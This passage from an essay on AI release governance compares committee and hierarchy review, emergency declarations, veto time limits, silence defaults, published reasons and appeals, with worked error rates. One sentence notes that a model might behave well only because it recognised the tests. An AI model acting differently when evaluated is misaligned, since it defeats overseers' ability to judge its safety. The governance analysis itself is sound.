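In the earlier emergency example, criminals attack hospitals with a rival's model, and the new model could repair the flaws they exploit. People die each day the release is delayed. If a wrong release was 50 times as bad as a wrong delay before the attacks, and the attacks make a delay 25 times as bad as it was, a wrong release is now only twice as bad as a wrong delay. One approval from the three reviewers in the first example would then be enough, whereas all three had to approve before. A fixed decision rule that is right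 in ordinary times can therefore cause deaths in an emergency.

Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee whose members evaluate a project at the same time causes less delay than a hierarchy that passes it from level to level. For example, three two-week reviews take six weeks in sequence but two weeks in parallel.

Wang's division is the fastest, because the company and the hospitals can act without waiting for anyone. But a chief executive who can bypass a commitment by declaring an emergency will be tempted to declare one when there isn't one, so a body that doesn't profit from the model should make that declaration. That body could allow the release only to hospitals and only for two weeks, if two of the other bodies agreed, instead of all of them. The developer should keep the model on its own servers, because the two-week limit couldn't be enforced once the hospitals had copies of the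 weights.

### Time limits, published reasons and appeals

A time limit can shorten the delays caused by a single body's veto. Suppose any one of the three reviewers can block a model for 30 days, after which the block continues only if a majority supports it. On the original figures, 48.8% of safe models are still delayed, but only 10.4% for more than 30 days. However, the majority will let through another 9.6% of unsafe models when the 30 days end, unless someone has learned something by then. A body that blocks a release should therefore have to say at the start what it intends to test.

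Deadlines also require a rule for what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer. In Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, which assumes that every reviewer reaches a decision, requiring everyone's approval selects the same projects as giving everyone a veto. But if the regulator never opens the file, requiring its approval keeps the model off sale, while giving it a veto lets the sale go ahead. The fairest default is that silence leaves the original commitment in force, so in the release case the developer would have to keep its promise. A request to relax the commitment would fail if the regulator didn't answer in time, and an extra restriction would lapse if nobody renewed it.

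Published reasons help outsiders tell a considered decision from a convenient one. Rost's test of accountability has three parts: outsiders can observe what a decision-maker does, an independent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. A company that publishes a risk report meets only the first. If each reviewer also had to publish its estimate of the risk separately from its view of how much risk is acceptable, the legislature could see which disagreements it ought to settle. Publication is less useful when the evidence is misleading, for example if the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

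An appeal adds another reviewer, so it changes the error rates too. Suppose one reviewer, who errs 20% of the time, makes the decision, and the losing side can appeal to a second reviewer with the same error rate.

- If only the developer can appeal, an unsafe model gets a second chance. The share that gets through rises from 20% to 36%, while the share of safe models held back falls from 20% to 4%.
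- If only the people at risk can appeal, the figures reverse.
- If both sides can appeal and the loser always does, the second reviewer makes every final decision and the error rate stays at 20%. The appeal has cost time and improved nothing.

Both sides should be able to appeal, but the appeal body should not repeat the original review. It could limit itself to hard look review, as courts do with a regulator's decisions, and send the case back if new test results have appeared.

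The developer will have lawyers ready to appeal if a release is blocked, but the millions of people who each face a tiny risk from a release won't, and many of them will never hear of the decision. A legislature could pay a public advocate to appeal on their behalf, with access to the confidential evidence. The advocate would need a short period, perhaps two weeks, between the decision to permit a release and the start of sales, because an appeal that succeeds after someone has used the model to make a pathogen comes too late.
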